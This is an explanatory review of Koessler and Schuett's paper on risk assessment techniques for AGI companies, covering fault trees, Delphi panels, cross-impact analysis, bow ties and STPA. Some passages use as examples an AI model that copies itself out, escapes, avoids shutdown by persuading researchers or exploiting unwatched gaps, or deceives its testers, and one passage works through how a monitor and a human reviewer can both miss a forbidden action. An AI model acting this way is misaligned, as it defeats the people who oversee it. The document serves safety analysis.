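# Koessler and Schuett's review of risk assessment techniques for AGI companies

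## What the paper set out to do and how it chose ten techniques

Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett's *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviews the methods that finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories use to judge how dangerous their activities are. It is written for AGI companies, which Koessler and Schuett define as companies with the stated goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that match or exceed humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as AGI companies. They picked ten techniques from the older industries and recommended them to AGI companies, some more strongly than others.

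*Risk Assessment at AGI Companies* appeared in July 2023 and circulates as a preprint. Koessler and Schuett were both at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation, and Koessler worked on the project through GovAI's 2023 Winter Research Fellowship. GovAI's page for the paper lists no journal version.

The review covers catastrophic risk, which Koessler and Schuett define loosely as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The term includes human extinction. They looked only at general techniques that already existed, so the review leaves out methods AI developers invented for their own use, such as tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities. It also leaves out red teaming (hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses) and other standard tools of information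 security. Koessler and Schuett expected risk managers in other industries to find the content obvious, but they wrote for companies that might not employ such people or might not have asked them.

### Risk assessment and the case for it

The paper takes its vocabulary from ISO 31000:2018, an international standard for risk management, which divides risk assessment into three steps. Risk identification means finding risks and their sources. Risk analysis means working out the causes, consequences and likelihood of each risk. Risk evaluation means comparing the result with the organisation's risk tolerance, the level of risk it is able or willing to accept, and deciding whether it can accept the risk or must treat it.

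Suppose a company is about to train a new model. During risk identification, the company might recognize that the model could copy itself to outside computers. During risk analysis, it would work out what would have to go wrong for that to happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. During risk evaluation, it would decide whether it can go ahead as planned. Whatever the company then does about the risk, such as cutting the training cluster off from the internet, is risk treatment, a separate stage that the paper mostly doesn't cover.

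Part of the case for the review came from a survey that Schuett had led a few months earlier. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AGI companies, academia and civil society to rate 50 statements about what AGI companies should do, and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Fifty of the respondents (98%) somewhat or strongly agreed that the companies should assess risks before deploying a model, and nobody disagreed. Forty-eight (94%) said the same about assessing risks before training, and three disagreed. The companies were already publishing pre-deployment assessments, but the survey team found no public information about assessments before training.

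The near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. About half the respondents worked at AGI companies, and Schuett and colleagues thought their list of invitees probably favoured people they already knew. They suggested that future surveys include people from safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power, the fields Koessler and Schuett later borrowed from. They also suspected that the abstract wording of the statements had raised agreement. It is easy to agree that a company should "conduct a risk assessment before training powerful models" when nobody has specified what would count as one.

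Another result from the same survey is quoted less often but is a better reason for the review. One statement was that AGI companies should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, such as ISO 31000. In response, 25.5% of respondents answered "I don't know", the highest share for any of the 50 items, and the authors concluded that many of them did not know what such a framework was. So although almost all respondents wanted risk assessments, a good number were unfamiliar with the standard way of organising them.

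### From more than 100 techniques to ten

Koessler and Schuett started from IEC 31010:2019, a standard that lists popular risk assessment techniques from across industries. They then searched finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for others, using textbooks, guidelines from international agencies and conversations with risk management experts. They chose these four fields for their long tradition of risk assessment, and the last three also because safety is critical in them. The search produced more than 100 techniques, though most of the popular ones were already on the IEC list.

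Four grounds for exclusion then shortened the list.

1. **Business risk only.** A catastrophe would fall on society as a whole, so a technique that counts only the company's own losses is no use. Business impact analysis, which identifies the processes a firm cannot afford to have interrupted, went out on this ground.
2. **Neglect of rare disasters.** The authors treat AI catastrophes as events of low probability and very high impact. They dropped techniques that play down the extremes, among them Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random inputs many times over to see how outcomes are distributed.
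3. **Routine human tasks.** Aviation and nuclear power have methods for making sure that people perform repetitive safety-critical jobs correctly. In 2023 the authors saw no routine task at an AGI company that could lead to catastrophe if an employee botched it.
4. **Hardware reliability.** Many older techniques exist to predict when parts will break, and the authors assumed that broken parts would matter much less for AI catastrophes than for aircraft or reactors.

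The third and fourth grounds depend on how AGI companies worked at the time, and Koessler and Schuett described when companies should reconsider. If overseeing a dangerous AI system becomes a regular job for employees, the methods for routine tasks become relevant. The hardware methods become relevant if AI systems become part of critical infrastructure or if safety starts to depend on mechanisms built into the chips.

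The fourth ground's name, which refers to hardware, is also somewhat misleading. Koessler and Schuett concede that most of these techniques work for things other than hardware. Their main objection is that AI systems and their risks may be too complex for methods that examine a system one component at a time.

That concern led Koessler and Schuett to favour techniques that can handle complex interactions between events, because they expected technical, economic, political and social factors to combine in an AI catastrophe. This is why they included system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which is not on the IEC list. They also favoured techniques that bring together people with different knowledge, since no single expert covers all of those factors, and techniques that give some clarity about the future, since there has never been an AI catastrophe to learn from. For the same reason, they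 put qualitative techniques ahead of quantitative ones, but they held that companies should at least try to quantify risks, because numbers make concerns concrete and easier to compare. Where several techniques did much the same job, they chose one to represent the group.

| Step | Technique | In brief | Strength of recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Risk typologies and taxonomies | Ordered categories of risks | Strongly recommended |
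| Identification | Scenario analysis | Possible futures, examined for the risks in them | Recommended |
| Identification | Fishbone method | A diagram that works back from a risk to its sources | Recommended |
| Analysis | Delphi technique | Repeated rounds of anonymous expert estimates | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Causal mapping | A map of how causes and consequences affect one another | Recommended |
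| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | A diagram of an event's causes and consequences, with the controls on each side | Recommended |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Expert estimates of how each event changes the odds of the others | Encouraged |
| Analysis | System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | A search for ways in which control of a whole system can fail | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | A table that ranks risks by consequence and likelihood | Strongly recommended |
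| Evaluation | Checklists | Standard questions for recurring decisions | Encouraged |

The strength of a recommendation does not match how well a technique meets the grounds for priority. Cross-impact analysis meets nearly all of them, and STPA is the technique best suited to complex systems, yet Koessler and Schuett only encourage companies to use these two. Both are hard to learn and slow to use, which evidently mattered a lot to them. They recommend risk matrices most strongly, even though these do not help untangle interactions between events, because they are easy and let a company compare risks.

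Koessler and Schuett also apply their criteria inconsistently. They excluded Monte Carlo simulation for neglecting rare events but kept cross-impact analysis, which usually relies on it, as they acknowledge when listing the technique's limitations. The criteria guided their judgement, but someone else applying them might not choose the same ten techniques. Koessler and Schuett give reasons for each choice but no scores.

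### Why fault trees and event trees are not among the ten

The most conspicuous omissions are two diagrams that nuclear engineers have used for decades. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had already proposed both for AI. Their *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017) is about the possibility that a superintelligence, an AI whose intelligence vastly exceeds humanity's across a broad range of domains, takes control and causes a catastrophe.

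A fault tree puts the undesired event at the top and traces it back to its causes, which the analyst joins with logic gates. An AND gate means that every cause below it must occur for the event above it to happen, while an OR gate means that one is enough. In Barrett and Baum's simple tree, catastrophe requires four conditions: superintelligence is physically possible, someone builds it, it gains a decisive advantage over humanity, and it acts unsafely. Each condition can branch further. For example, humans might build a superintelligence directly or build a lesser AI that improves itself until it becomes one, so an OR gate joins those two routes.

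An event tree works in the opposite direction, from a starting event or an open question forward to the possible outcomes, with a probability on each branch. The two authors use one event tree to consider whether superintelligence is possible at all, with two branches, and another to consider when a decisive intellectual breakthrough might come, with a branch for every year from 2015 to 2100.

Either diagram can yield a probability for the final outcome if the analyst can supply probabilities for the parts. But Barrett and Baum acknowledged that large portions of any such model would have to rely on expert judgement because there would be no data, and that expert predictions about AI had a poor record. Their companion paper, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), has a much larger tree and includes no probabilities. They labelled some gates "AND/OR?" because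 they could not say which type was right. They still thought the exercise worthwhile because it could show where the uncertainties lie and where an intervention might help.

Koessler and Schuett thought that the two techniques, used on their own, may be too simple for AI catastrophes. The trees reduce a tangle of technical, economic and political causes to events that either happen or do not, linked in chains that run in one direction. They allowed that variations on the trees could be very useful. They had other complaints about the earlier chapter: it gave no criteria for choosing its techniques, it considered only the takeover scenario, and it addressed decision-makers in general, with no particular attention to AGI companies. (Barrett and Baum both commented on a draft of the review, according to its acknowledgements.)

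The complaint about binary events seems overstated, at least for event trees, since the tree of breakthrough years has 86 branches. The complaint about one-way chains is stronger, because a tree has no natural way to show a loop such as competition between companies, where one company's release speeds up a rival's, which then speeds up the first company's next release.

A made-up example, which neither pair of authors uses, shows how a related problem can make the arithmetic wrong. A company wants to know how often a forbidden action by one of its models will go unstopped. This happens if an automated monitor misses the action (A) and a human reviewer also misses it (B), or if the action goes through a channel that nobody watches (C). The chances are 0.01 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.001 for C.

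If the three are independent, the analyst multiplies through the AND gate and then combines the result with C at the OR gate:

- P(A and B) = 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002
- P(top event) = 1 − (1 − 0.0002)(1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0012

Now suppose that the reviewer looks only at what the monitor flags. Whenever the monitor misses something, the reviewer misses it too, so B always follows A. The overall chance of B can still be 0.02, because the reviewer also makes mistakes of their own. But the chance of A and B together is now simply the chance of A:

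- P(A and B) = 0.01
- P(top event) = 1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.011

The answer is about nine times higher, though none of the three input probabilities has changed. In the independent case, most of the risk comes from the unwatched channel, so the company should deal with that first. In the dependent case, the advice changes because about nine-tenths of the risk comes from the monitor and the reviewer failing together.

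This is a difficulty for fault trees and not a refutation of them. An analyst who knows how the reviewer works can put the dependence into the tree. Nuclear engineers do this routinely in probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how severe accidents are from models of the event sequences that lead to them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles failures that share a cause. For a group of m similar components, the method takes all recorded failure events and calculates the fraction in which exactly k components failed together:

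α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

Here n_k is the number of events in which k components failed from the same cause. For one category of motor-driven pump failures, two pumps fail together in about 1.1% of cases, and in about 3.5% of cases among failures with an environmental cause, such as heat or debris.

These fractions come from a database of actual plant failures. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and they expect the estimates to become harder to make. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so an AGI company could draw the dependence between A and B in its tree but would often have to guess how strong it is.

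The review still includes forms of the two trees. Koessler and Schuett point out that a fault tree forms the left side of a bow tie diagram and an event tree the right side, and that the fishbone method is effectively a special kind of fault tree. They admit that the fishbone and the bow tie are also too simple for complex interactions, but include them because the fishbone sorts causes into categories and the bow tie shows the controls, the measures meant to make the event less likely or less harmful. That is a reasonable trade for a company that is new to risk assessment. However, the bow tie as they describe it has no logic gates or probabilities, so it shows a company's defences without estimating how often they will fail.

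### Other techniques the authors turned down

The appendix has 35 entries for excluded techniques, each with a reason. The four formal grounds for exclusion account for fewer than half of them. Most of the others were excluded because they resembled a technique the authors had already chosen or were too vague to guide anyone.

Failure modes and effects analysis is probably the best-known technique after fault trees. The analyst divides a system into elements and lists how each could fail, why, and with what effect. Koessler and Schuett rejected it for much the same reason as fault trees, because it is a traditional hardware technique that may be too simple for interacting causes. It also overlaps with the fishbone and bow tie methods, which have the advantage of producing a diagram. Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make mistakes at each stage of a task. They excluded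 it as a technique for routine work, and it needs data on human performance that AGI companies would not have.

The reasons for two other exclusions are harder to accept. Bayesian networks are diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. Koessler and Schuett excluded them as similar to cross-impact analysis, which can represent more complex interactions. That reason is fair when events influence each other in both directions, as competing companies do. But a Bayesian network would easily handle the monitor and the reviewer. They also say that software for Bayesian networks is readily available, while they describe cross-impact analysis as very complicated and time-consuming.

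The other is the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that a company could not reasonably reduce it any further. Koessler and Schuett left it out because it is similar to risk matrices, which are more common. But a matrix ranks a risk by its consequence and likelihood, neither of which shows how hard the risk would be to reduce. Two risks could share a cell even if one would take an afternoon to fix and the other would require cancelling the model.

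## Techniques for finding risks and estimating their likelihood

Six of the ten techniques help a company find risks, trace how they affect one another and estimate how likely they are.

### Scenario analysis

The company starts a scenario analysis by identifying driving forces, the few events or trends that will most shape the future on some question. It combines them into several possible futures, writes a story of how each might come about, and discusses which risks each would create or worsen. A common version uses the two most important forces and gives each two values. In Koessler and Schuett's example from the energy industry, natural gas development is either favourable or unfavourable, and the government either directs the industry or leaves it alone, which makes four scenarios. Each additional force with two values doubles the number of scenarios, so six forces would make 64.

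AGI companies could write scenarios about AI progress, their market and geopolitics, covering periods from a few months to several years. Koessler and Schuett also want them to work through emergencies, such as a model leaking or escaping onto the internet. Companies can later check their written scenarios to see whether events are following one of the bad ones.

As Koessler and Schuett concede, there is little evidence that scenarios developed this way come true. The method also gives no guidance on which forces to choose, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. The lack of evidence matters less if nobody treats the scenarios as predictions, because they can be useful without coming true. *Futures and Foresight* (2009), a research note from the UK Parliament, describes them as plausible stories that help people accept uncertainty and look for strategies that would work in different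 futures. However, a company cannot use them to estimate likelihood.

### The fishbone method

The fishbone method works backwards from an undesired event to its causes. The event goes at the head of a diagram shaped like a fish skeleton, and each large bone represents a category of causes. Common categories are machinery, manpower, milieu (the surroundings), methods, management and money. Within each category, participants keep asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful.

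Suppose the event is the failure of an aircraft tyre. The group might list mismatched tyres as a cause under machinery. It then asks how the mismatch could happen. One answer the airline can act on is that someone replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

An AGI company might put "AI system seeks power" at the head of a fishbone diagram. Koessler and Schuett also suggest using the method to plan tests of a model, by asking how the model could avoid shutdown during them. One bone could cover the researchers, because the model might persuade them not to shut it down. Another could cover the test procedure, which might leave the model unwatched during a shift change.

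Each chain of causes runs in one direction, so the diagram cannot show feedback loops. This makes the method unsuitable for analysing competition between AI companies. A group that forgets a category will also miss the causes that belong in it. Asking "why?" may reveal little new about a problem people have already thought about for years.

### Typologies and taxonomies

A good set of categories makes such gaps less likely. Koessler and Schuett distinguish typologies, which are based on abstract concepts, from taxonomies, which are based on empirical data, though many schemes mix the two in practice. Biological laboratories use a taxonomy that classifies viruses by their genome, structure and way of replicating. Aviation uses a typology of the causes of human mistakes that separates hidden weaknesses in the system from unsafe acts by individuals. Koessler and Schuett think typologies suit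 AI catastrophes, because no data on them exist, and taxonomies suit the sources of those catastrophes, for which there are some data.

To build either, a company lists known risks, sorts them into categories that ideally do not overlap, and looks for what is missing. A typology by Google DeepMind researchers is one example. Its columns are technical reasons why an AI system might pursue the wrong goal: a flaw in the objective its developers gave it, a goal it learned wrongly from training, or both. Its rows are two routes to catastrophe, a single power-seeking system and the interaction of several systems. The researchers filled four of the six cells with published scenarios and put question marks in the other two, which both concern interacting systems. A risk team would want to know whether those cases are implausible or have been neglected.

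Because no single scheme is likely to be complete, Koessler and Schuett want companies to keep at least two complementary typologies of catastrophic risk and several taxonomies for each source of risk, and to update them every few months. This is a lot of work. Google DeepMind's taxonomy of language model risks alone has 23 authors. A second typology helps only if it divides the subject differently from the first. For example, a typology that sorts catastrophes by the critical system affected might draw attention to food supplies failing because people trust AI too much, which a list of ways AI can go wrong could easily omit.

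### Causal mapping

A causal map can show the feedback loops that a fishbone diagram leaves out. A group brainstorms events related to an issue, clusters related ones, and draws arrows to show which events influence which. The group then looks for events with many arrows, for clusters and for feedback loops. In a project to connect renewable energy to a local grid, missed deadlines, rising energy prices and tenants who decline to sign up might all have arrows pointing to higher costs.

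Koessler and Schuett suggest mapping how a model's dangerous capabilities depend on one another, which could help a company decide what to test for. They also suggest mapping how outside audits affect competition. They reproduce an existing map of AI regulation, which includes a loop in which ineffective rules reduce support for new ones.

An ordinary causal map gives no likelihoods, which is its main limit. An arrow from one company's release to a rival's shows that the first encourages the second, but not how strongly. Some variations put numbers on the arrows, but most users do not apply them. A company that wants a probability has to get it elsewhere, usually by asking experts if the event has no historical record.

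### The Delphi technique

The Delphi technique is a procedure for asking experts. RAND, the American research organisation that developed it for military questions, tested it in an extensive set of experiments in 1968. The usual steps are these:

1. The organisers write questions that have definite answers, such as the probability of an event by a certain date.
2. They send them to a panel, which may have a handful of members or more than a hundred.
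3. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
4. The organisers share the answers and the reasons with the whole panel, without names.
5. The experts revise their answers if they wish, and the cycle repeats until they agree or their opinions stop changing. This typically takes two to four rounds.

Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a famous colleague or drop an earlier answer without losing face. Sharing reasons may show experts a fact they did not know or a question they misread, while an average alone would show only that others disagree. The stopping rule also allows a panel to finish without agreeing. If two camps have read each other's arguments and neither changes its view, the organisers should report the split.

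Koessler and Schuett propose two main uses for expert judgment. Before releasing a model, a company could ask experts how likely the release is to make competitors launch similar models or to attract investors to them. OpenAI consulted professional forecasters before it launched GPT-4, and they predicted that delaying the launch would reduce competitive pressure. Before training a model, a company could show experts the planned architecture, data and computing power and ask which dangerous capabilities might appear. For this second use, outside experts need information that the company may not want to share, even under a non-disclosure agreement. The process can also take months.

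### The evidence on Delphi forecasts

Koessler and Schuett call the Delphi technique "potentially fairly accurate", relying mostly on a review of experiments, Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi panels were more accurate than the average of individual judgements in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with groups that met and talked without a set structure, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured group methods, so much of the benefit may come from having any structure at all. They also warned that the typical laboratory version differs considerably from the original concept, which makes it hard to generalise from the results. According to Koessler and Schuett, the advantage applies to short-term forecasts and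 to quantities whose true value the organisers already know.

Koessler and Schuett found what seemed to be the only study of long-term accuracy, a 2011 paper by Parente and Anderson-Parente. It looked back over 30 years at a panel's forecasts about the mental health profession in the United States. The panel correctly judged whether an event would occur in 14 of 18 scenarios, and its timing for those 14 was right to within about one to five years.

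A score of 14 out of 18 is 78%, but the sample is tiny. If the scenarios count as independent trials, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 91%, and the low end is little better than chance. The scenarios also concerned gradual change in a profession that the panel knew well. An AGI company would need to know whether a panel can tell a 1% probability of catastrophe from a 10% probability, and a score for yes-or-no answers doesn't show that. Because such disasters are rare, a panel could score very well by always answering "no", even though it would miss any that happened.

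Other long-term checks exist, although the review does not mention them. Japan has used the Delphi method to survey experts about future technology since the early 1970s. In *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body, summarised how the first five surveys had turned out. Assessors judged that about 70% of the topics had come about at least in part. But only 28% of the first survey's topics had fully come about some 20 years later, and the share for the fifth survey was 10%. The institute's later *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) puts the overall share at about two-thirds, again including partial successes. Yokoo and Okuwada concluded in *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities in Japan* (2012) that the surveys were useful for seeing the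 direction of technological development, though their effectiveness varied.

Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* describes how researchers later asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their predictions. The predictions had been too optimistic, and many contributors were disillusioned with the whole project.

The Japanese record is the more encouraging of the two, but it mostly concerns technologies that people were trying to build. Nobody is trying to bring about an AI catastrophe in the same way, and companies and governments would try to stop one if they saw it coming. None of these studies tested forecasts of unprecedented events. Koessler and Schuett accept that such events are especially hard to forecast and advise against taking Delphi results at face value.

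### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Since the review appeared, researchers have applied the technique to AI risks on a large scale. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated 24 categories of risk from an existing taxonomy. In the second and third rounds, they saw how the panel had answered, read anonymous reasons, and could change their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

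For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. Without new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With the additional efforts, it was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24. The table gives the averages for four of the most severe risks, with 95% confidence intervals where Saeri and colleagues report them in the main text.

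| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

In these estimates, "catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion and harms such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. A very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would therefore count, although it might fall well short of what Koessler and Schuett mean by a catastrophe. The probabilities also can't be combined as if the risks were independent, which would turn a 10% chance for each of 18 risks into a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, of at least one catastrophe. The risks are probably correlated, and the categories overlap, since an AI that helps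 someone make a biological weapon fits both of the first two rows. The experts did not estimate the combined probability.

The experts often reached a consensus that users and the public are highly vulnerable, and that the developers of general-purpose AI bear primary responsibility for dealing with the risks. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% lay exactly on it. They did not apply this test to the probabilities of catastrophe, on which the experts differed sharply. An average of 20% could come from a panel in which everyone says 20%, or from one in which a fifth are certain of disaster and the rest rule it out. The confidence intervals show only how much the average might shift with a different sample of similar experts, not whether the experts are right.

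Even where a Delphi panel does agree, the procedure may account for part of the agreement. In Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, an analysis of a later Japanese survey, repeating the questions made opinions converge, especially on when a technology would arrive. Experts also tend to read the same papers and share the same assumptions. Suppose their individual errors have variance σ² and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in the average of n experts is then:

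σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 100 experts and no correlation, averaging removes 99% of the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, it removes just under half, and inviting another thousand experts would barely help. (The correlation is made up for illustration, since nobody has measured it for this panel.)

The estimates also depend on which experts are asked. Koessler and Schuett recommended outside forecasters with a strong track record. Saeri and colleagues instead chose specialists in AI risk because they doubted that general forecasters knew enough about 24 technical areas. They acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their peers. The results are good evidence of which risks informed and probably rather concerned people think deserve attention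 first. A company could use them as a starting point for a risk matrix, but it should not treat 21.5% as a measured frequency, or as meaningfully higher than 21.0%.

### Cross-impact analysis

The Delphi panel rated each risk separately. In cross-impact analysis, experts also estimate how one event would affect the likelihood of another. The company lists the events that could contribute to an issue as both the rows and the columns of a table. Experts estimate the probability of each event on its own, then its conditional probability given each of the others, written P(A | B) for the probability of A if B occurs. Ten events require ten separate estimates and 90 conditional ones. Experts can instead use a rough scale, such as −3 to 3, but Koessler and Schuett recommend that companies try for probabilities.

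People rarely give that many probabilities without contradicting themselves, so the next step is to check whether the numbers can all be true together. As an illustration, suppose that experts asked about the next year give these estimates:

- P(a rival releases a new model) = 0.4
- P(the rival completes a funding round) = 0.5
- P(release | funding round) = 0.9

The probability that the funding round and the release both happen is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. This can't be right, because the release has a total probability of only 0.4. Given their separate probabilities, the conditional estimate can be at most 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The experts must lower it, raise their estimate for the release, or lower the one for the funding round.

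Suppose the experts settle on 0.6. The joint probability is now 0.3, which is possible. The probability of a release if there is no funding round must then be (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.2. The probability of a funding round given a release, which has its own cell in the table, must be 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. If the experts wrote 0.5 there, they have contradicted themselves again. The check only detects inconsistencies, so estimates that pass it can still be wrong.

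Once the table is consistent, software can map the strongest links and generate scenarios. The company can also vary one input, such as its own decision to release a model, and see how the other probabilities change. Koessler and Schuett propose that AGI companies do this before important decisions, for example to estimate how a release would affect rivals' releases, funding rounds and the founding of new companies. They suggest starting with a group of internal experts, because a full analysis with outside experts can take months.

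Koessler and Schuett found theoretical arguments for the accuracy of cross-impact analysis but no empirical studies. It therefore has even less evidence behind it than the Delphi technique, and it needs far more estimates from the same sort of people. It also usually relies on Monte Carlo simulation, which Koessler and Schuett excluded as a separate technique because it handles rare events poorly. The computer simulates the future many times, adjusting the chances of the other events whenever one occurs, and then reports the most frequent combinations. A catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about once in 10,000 runs, so it would not make a list of the most likely scenarios. An analyst can partly correct for this by running more simulations and looking specifically for the worst outcomes, provided that the table of events included the catastrophe.

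## Techniques for checking controls and deciding what is acceptable

The likelihood of a disaster depends partly on the controls meant to prevent it, so a company also has to check whether those controls would work. It can do this with bow tie analysis and STPA. Checklists and risk matrices then help the company decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Bow tie analysis

Koessler and Schuett give the example of users evading a model's rate limits, which cap the number of requests a customer can send through the company's API. The diagram has this event in the middle, causes and preventive controls on the left, and consequences and reactive controls on the right. The table matches each cause with a control that might stop it. These matches are only illustrative, because Koessler and Schuett don't pair the causes and controls they list.

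| Cause | Preventive control |
|---|---|
| A user opens many accounts to get more access keys | A limit on requests from each internet address |
| A user breaks into other people's accounts and steals their keys | Stronger authentication |
| A user runs the same key on several devices at once | A limit on devices per key |

One consequence on the right-hand side is that the user collects enough of the model's output to train another model on it. Researchers had already done this, presumably legally. The reactive controls are automated alerts for abnormal usage, human review of customer activity, and suspension of offending accounts. More elaborate versions also include what could weaken each control and the routine work, such as audits and training, that keeps the controls effective.

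The diagram quickly shows whether any cause has no control against it. But, like a fishbone diagram, it does not show interactions, including those between controls. In the rate-limit example, suppose each account may send 10,000 requests a day and the alert flags accounts close to that limit. Someone with 50 accounts could send 5,000 requests from each, or 250,000 a day, without triggering the alert. Opening extra accounts would get around both the rate limit and the alert, which the diagram shows as separate defences. Suspending the accounts afterwards would not recover output already copied.

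Koessler and Schuett admit that a bow tie diagram often only records what people already know. It can still help a company explain its defences to its leadership or an auditor. However, an attacker could also learn about the defences from the diagram, so the company has to protect some of its bow ties very well.

### System-theoretic process analysis

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed STPA for complex systems, especially those that include software. As *RL-STPA* (2026) explains, the method treats accidents as the result of inadequate control and not as chains of component failures. Koessler and Schuett illustrate the steps with an aircraft:

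1. **Losses.** The analysts define the system and list the outcomes they want to avoid, such as deaths, injuries and damage to the plane.
2. **Hazards.** They list states of the system that could lead to a loss. The plane might leave its runway or come too close to another object.
3. **Constraints.** They turn each hazard round. The plane must stay on its runway and keep a safe distance from other objects.
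4. **Control structure.** They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including the feedback each controller receives. In the wheel-braking system, the flight crew, an automatic brake controller and a hydraulic controller together control the hydraulics and, through them, the wheels.
5. **Unsafe control actions.** For each action, they ask whether a hazard could arise if the controller does not take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it too early or too late, or stops too soon or continues too long. For example, the crew might not brake by hand when the automatic brake is doing too little.
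6. **Causes.** They work out why each unsafe action might happen. While the anti-skid system is operating, the wheel speed signal may momentarily fall to zero, which gives both controllers a false picture of what the plane is doing.

The wheel speed signal shows how an accident could happen with every component working. On a wet runway, a braked wheel can stop turning while the plane is still sliding forward. The sensor correctly reports a wheel speed of zero. If the designers programmed the automatic controller to treat zero as a sign that the plane has stopped, the controller stops braking, as intended. The crew expects the automatic brake to work and steps in too late. An engineer who tested the sensor, controller and brakes separately would find nothing wrong with them, because the mistake is in the assumption that the plane has stopped once a wheel stops turning.

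Koessler and Schuett think STPA is probably more helpful for keeping AI systems under control than for giving them the right goals. Before training a model, a company could treat the model, the hardware and the staff as one system and define the loss as the model escaping human control. Hazards would include the model gaining internet access or avoiding shutdown, and tests during training would act as sensors. They list deception and manipulation by the model among the possible causes of unsafe control actions, so the analysts would have to ask how far they can trust the test results.

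The inventors of STPA say it finds more causes of undesired events than older methods, while a risk assessment textbook by Rausand and Haugen suggests it may find different ones. A company with enough time could use STPA alone if it found everything the older methods find, but if it finds different causes, a company that drops the older methods will miss some. Because STPA is slow, Koessler and Schuett advise companies to start with bow ties and use STPA for the issues that turn out to be complex. They also suggest paying an outside organisation to carry out STPA.

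The effort required may not always be prohibitive. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate was made in hindsight, and it does not show whether a bow tie would have revealed the same defects.

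### STPA applied to AI

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, which predates Koessler and Schuett's review, gives evidence on how AI companies might receive the method. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies, all of whom worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviews took place between June and August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The interviewer introduced STPA with the example of a new surgical technique, and failure modes and effects analysis with the example of a car tyre. Each introduction took about five minutes and each discussion about ten. Participants then described how they would apply the steps to a system they had assessed before.

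They liked the structure of both methods, and many appreciated that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose. They were less sure where to draw the boundary of the system, or how either method would work for a language model with no single application. One researcher had found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system, which STPA requires. A product manager thought that companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person". Several wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before investing in it.

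These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, who also ran out of time to properly discuss the last step, looking for causes. The interviews are therefore better evidence about obstacles to adopting STPA than about how well it works. They also concerned harms such as discrimination more than catastrophes.

Researchers later applied STPA. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports three case studies, on linear regression, reinforcement learning and text-to-image models, in which STPA helped detect possible sources of harm in development and use. Mylius found that STPA's structured analysis could identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) cites several applications to frontier AI.

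The complexity that worried Koessler and Schuett remains a problem. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of public-sector algorithms, asked participants only to map the system because the full analysis was too complex, and the researchers completed the rest themselves. Some researchers now use language models to reduce the labour, but this adds another component that can go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the researchers' own AI-assisted safety tool. One hazard it identifies is that the tool might email a report that still has unresolved validation errors.

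### Checklists

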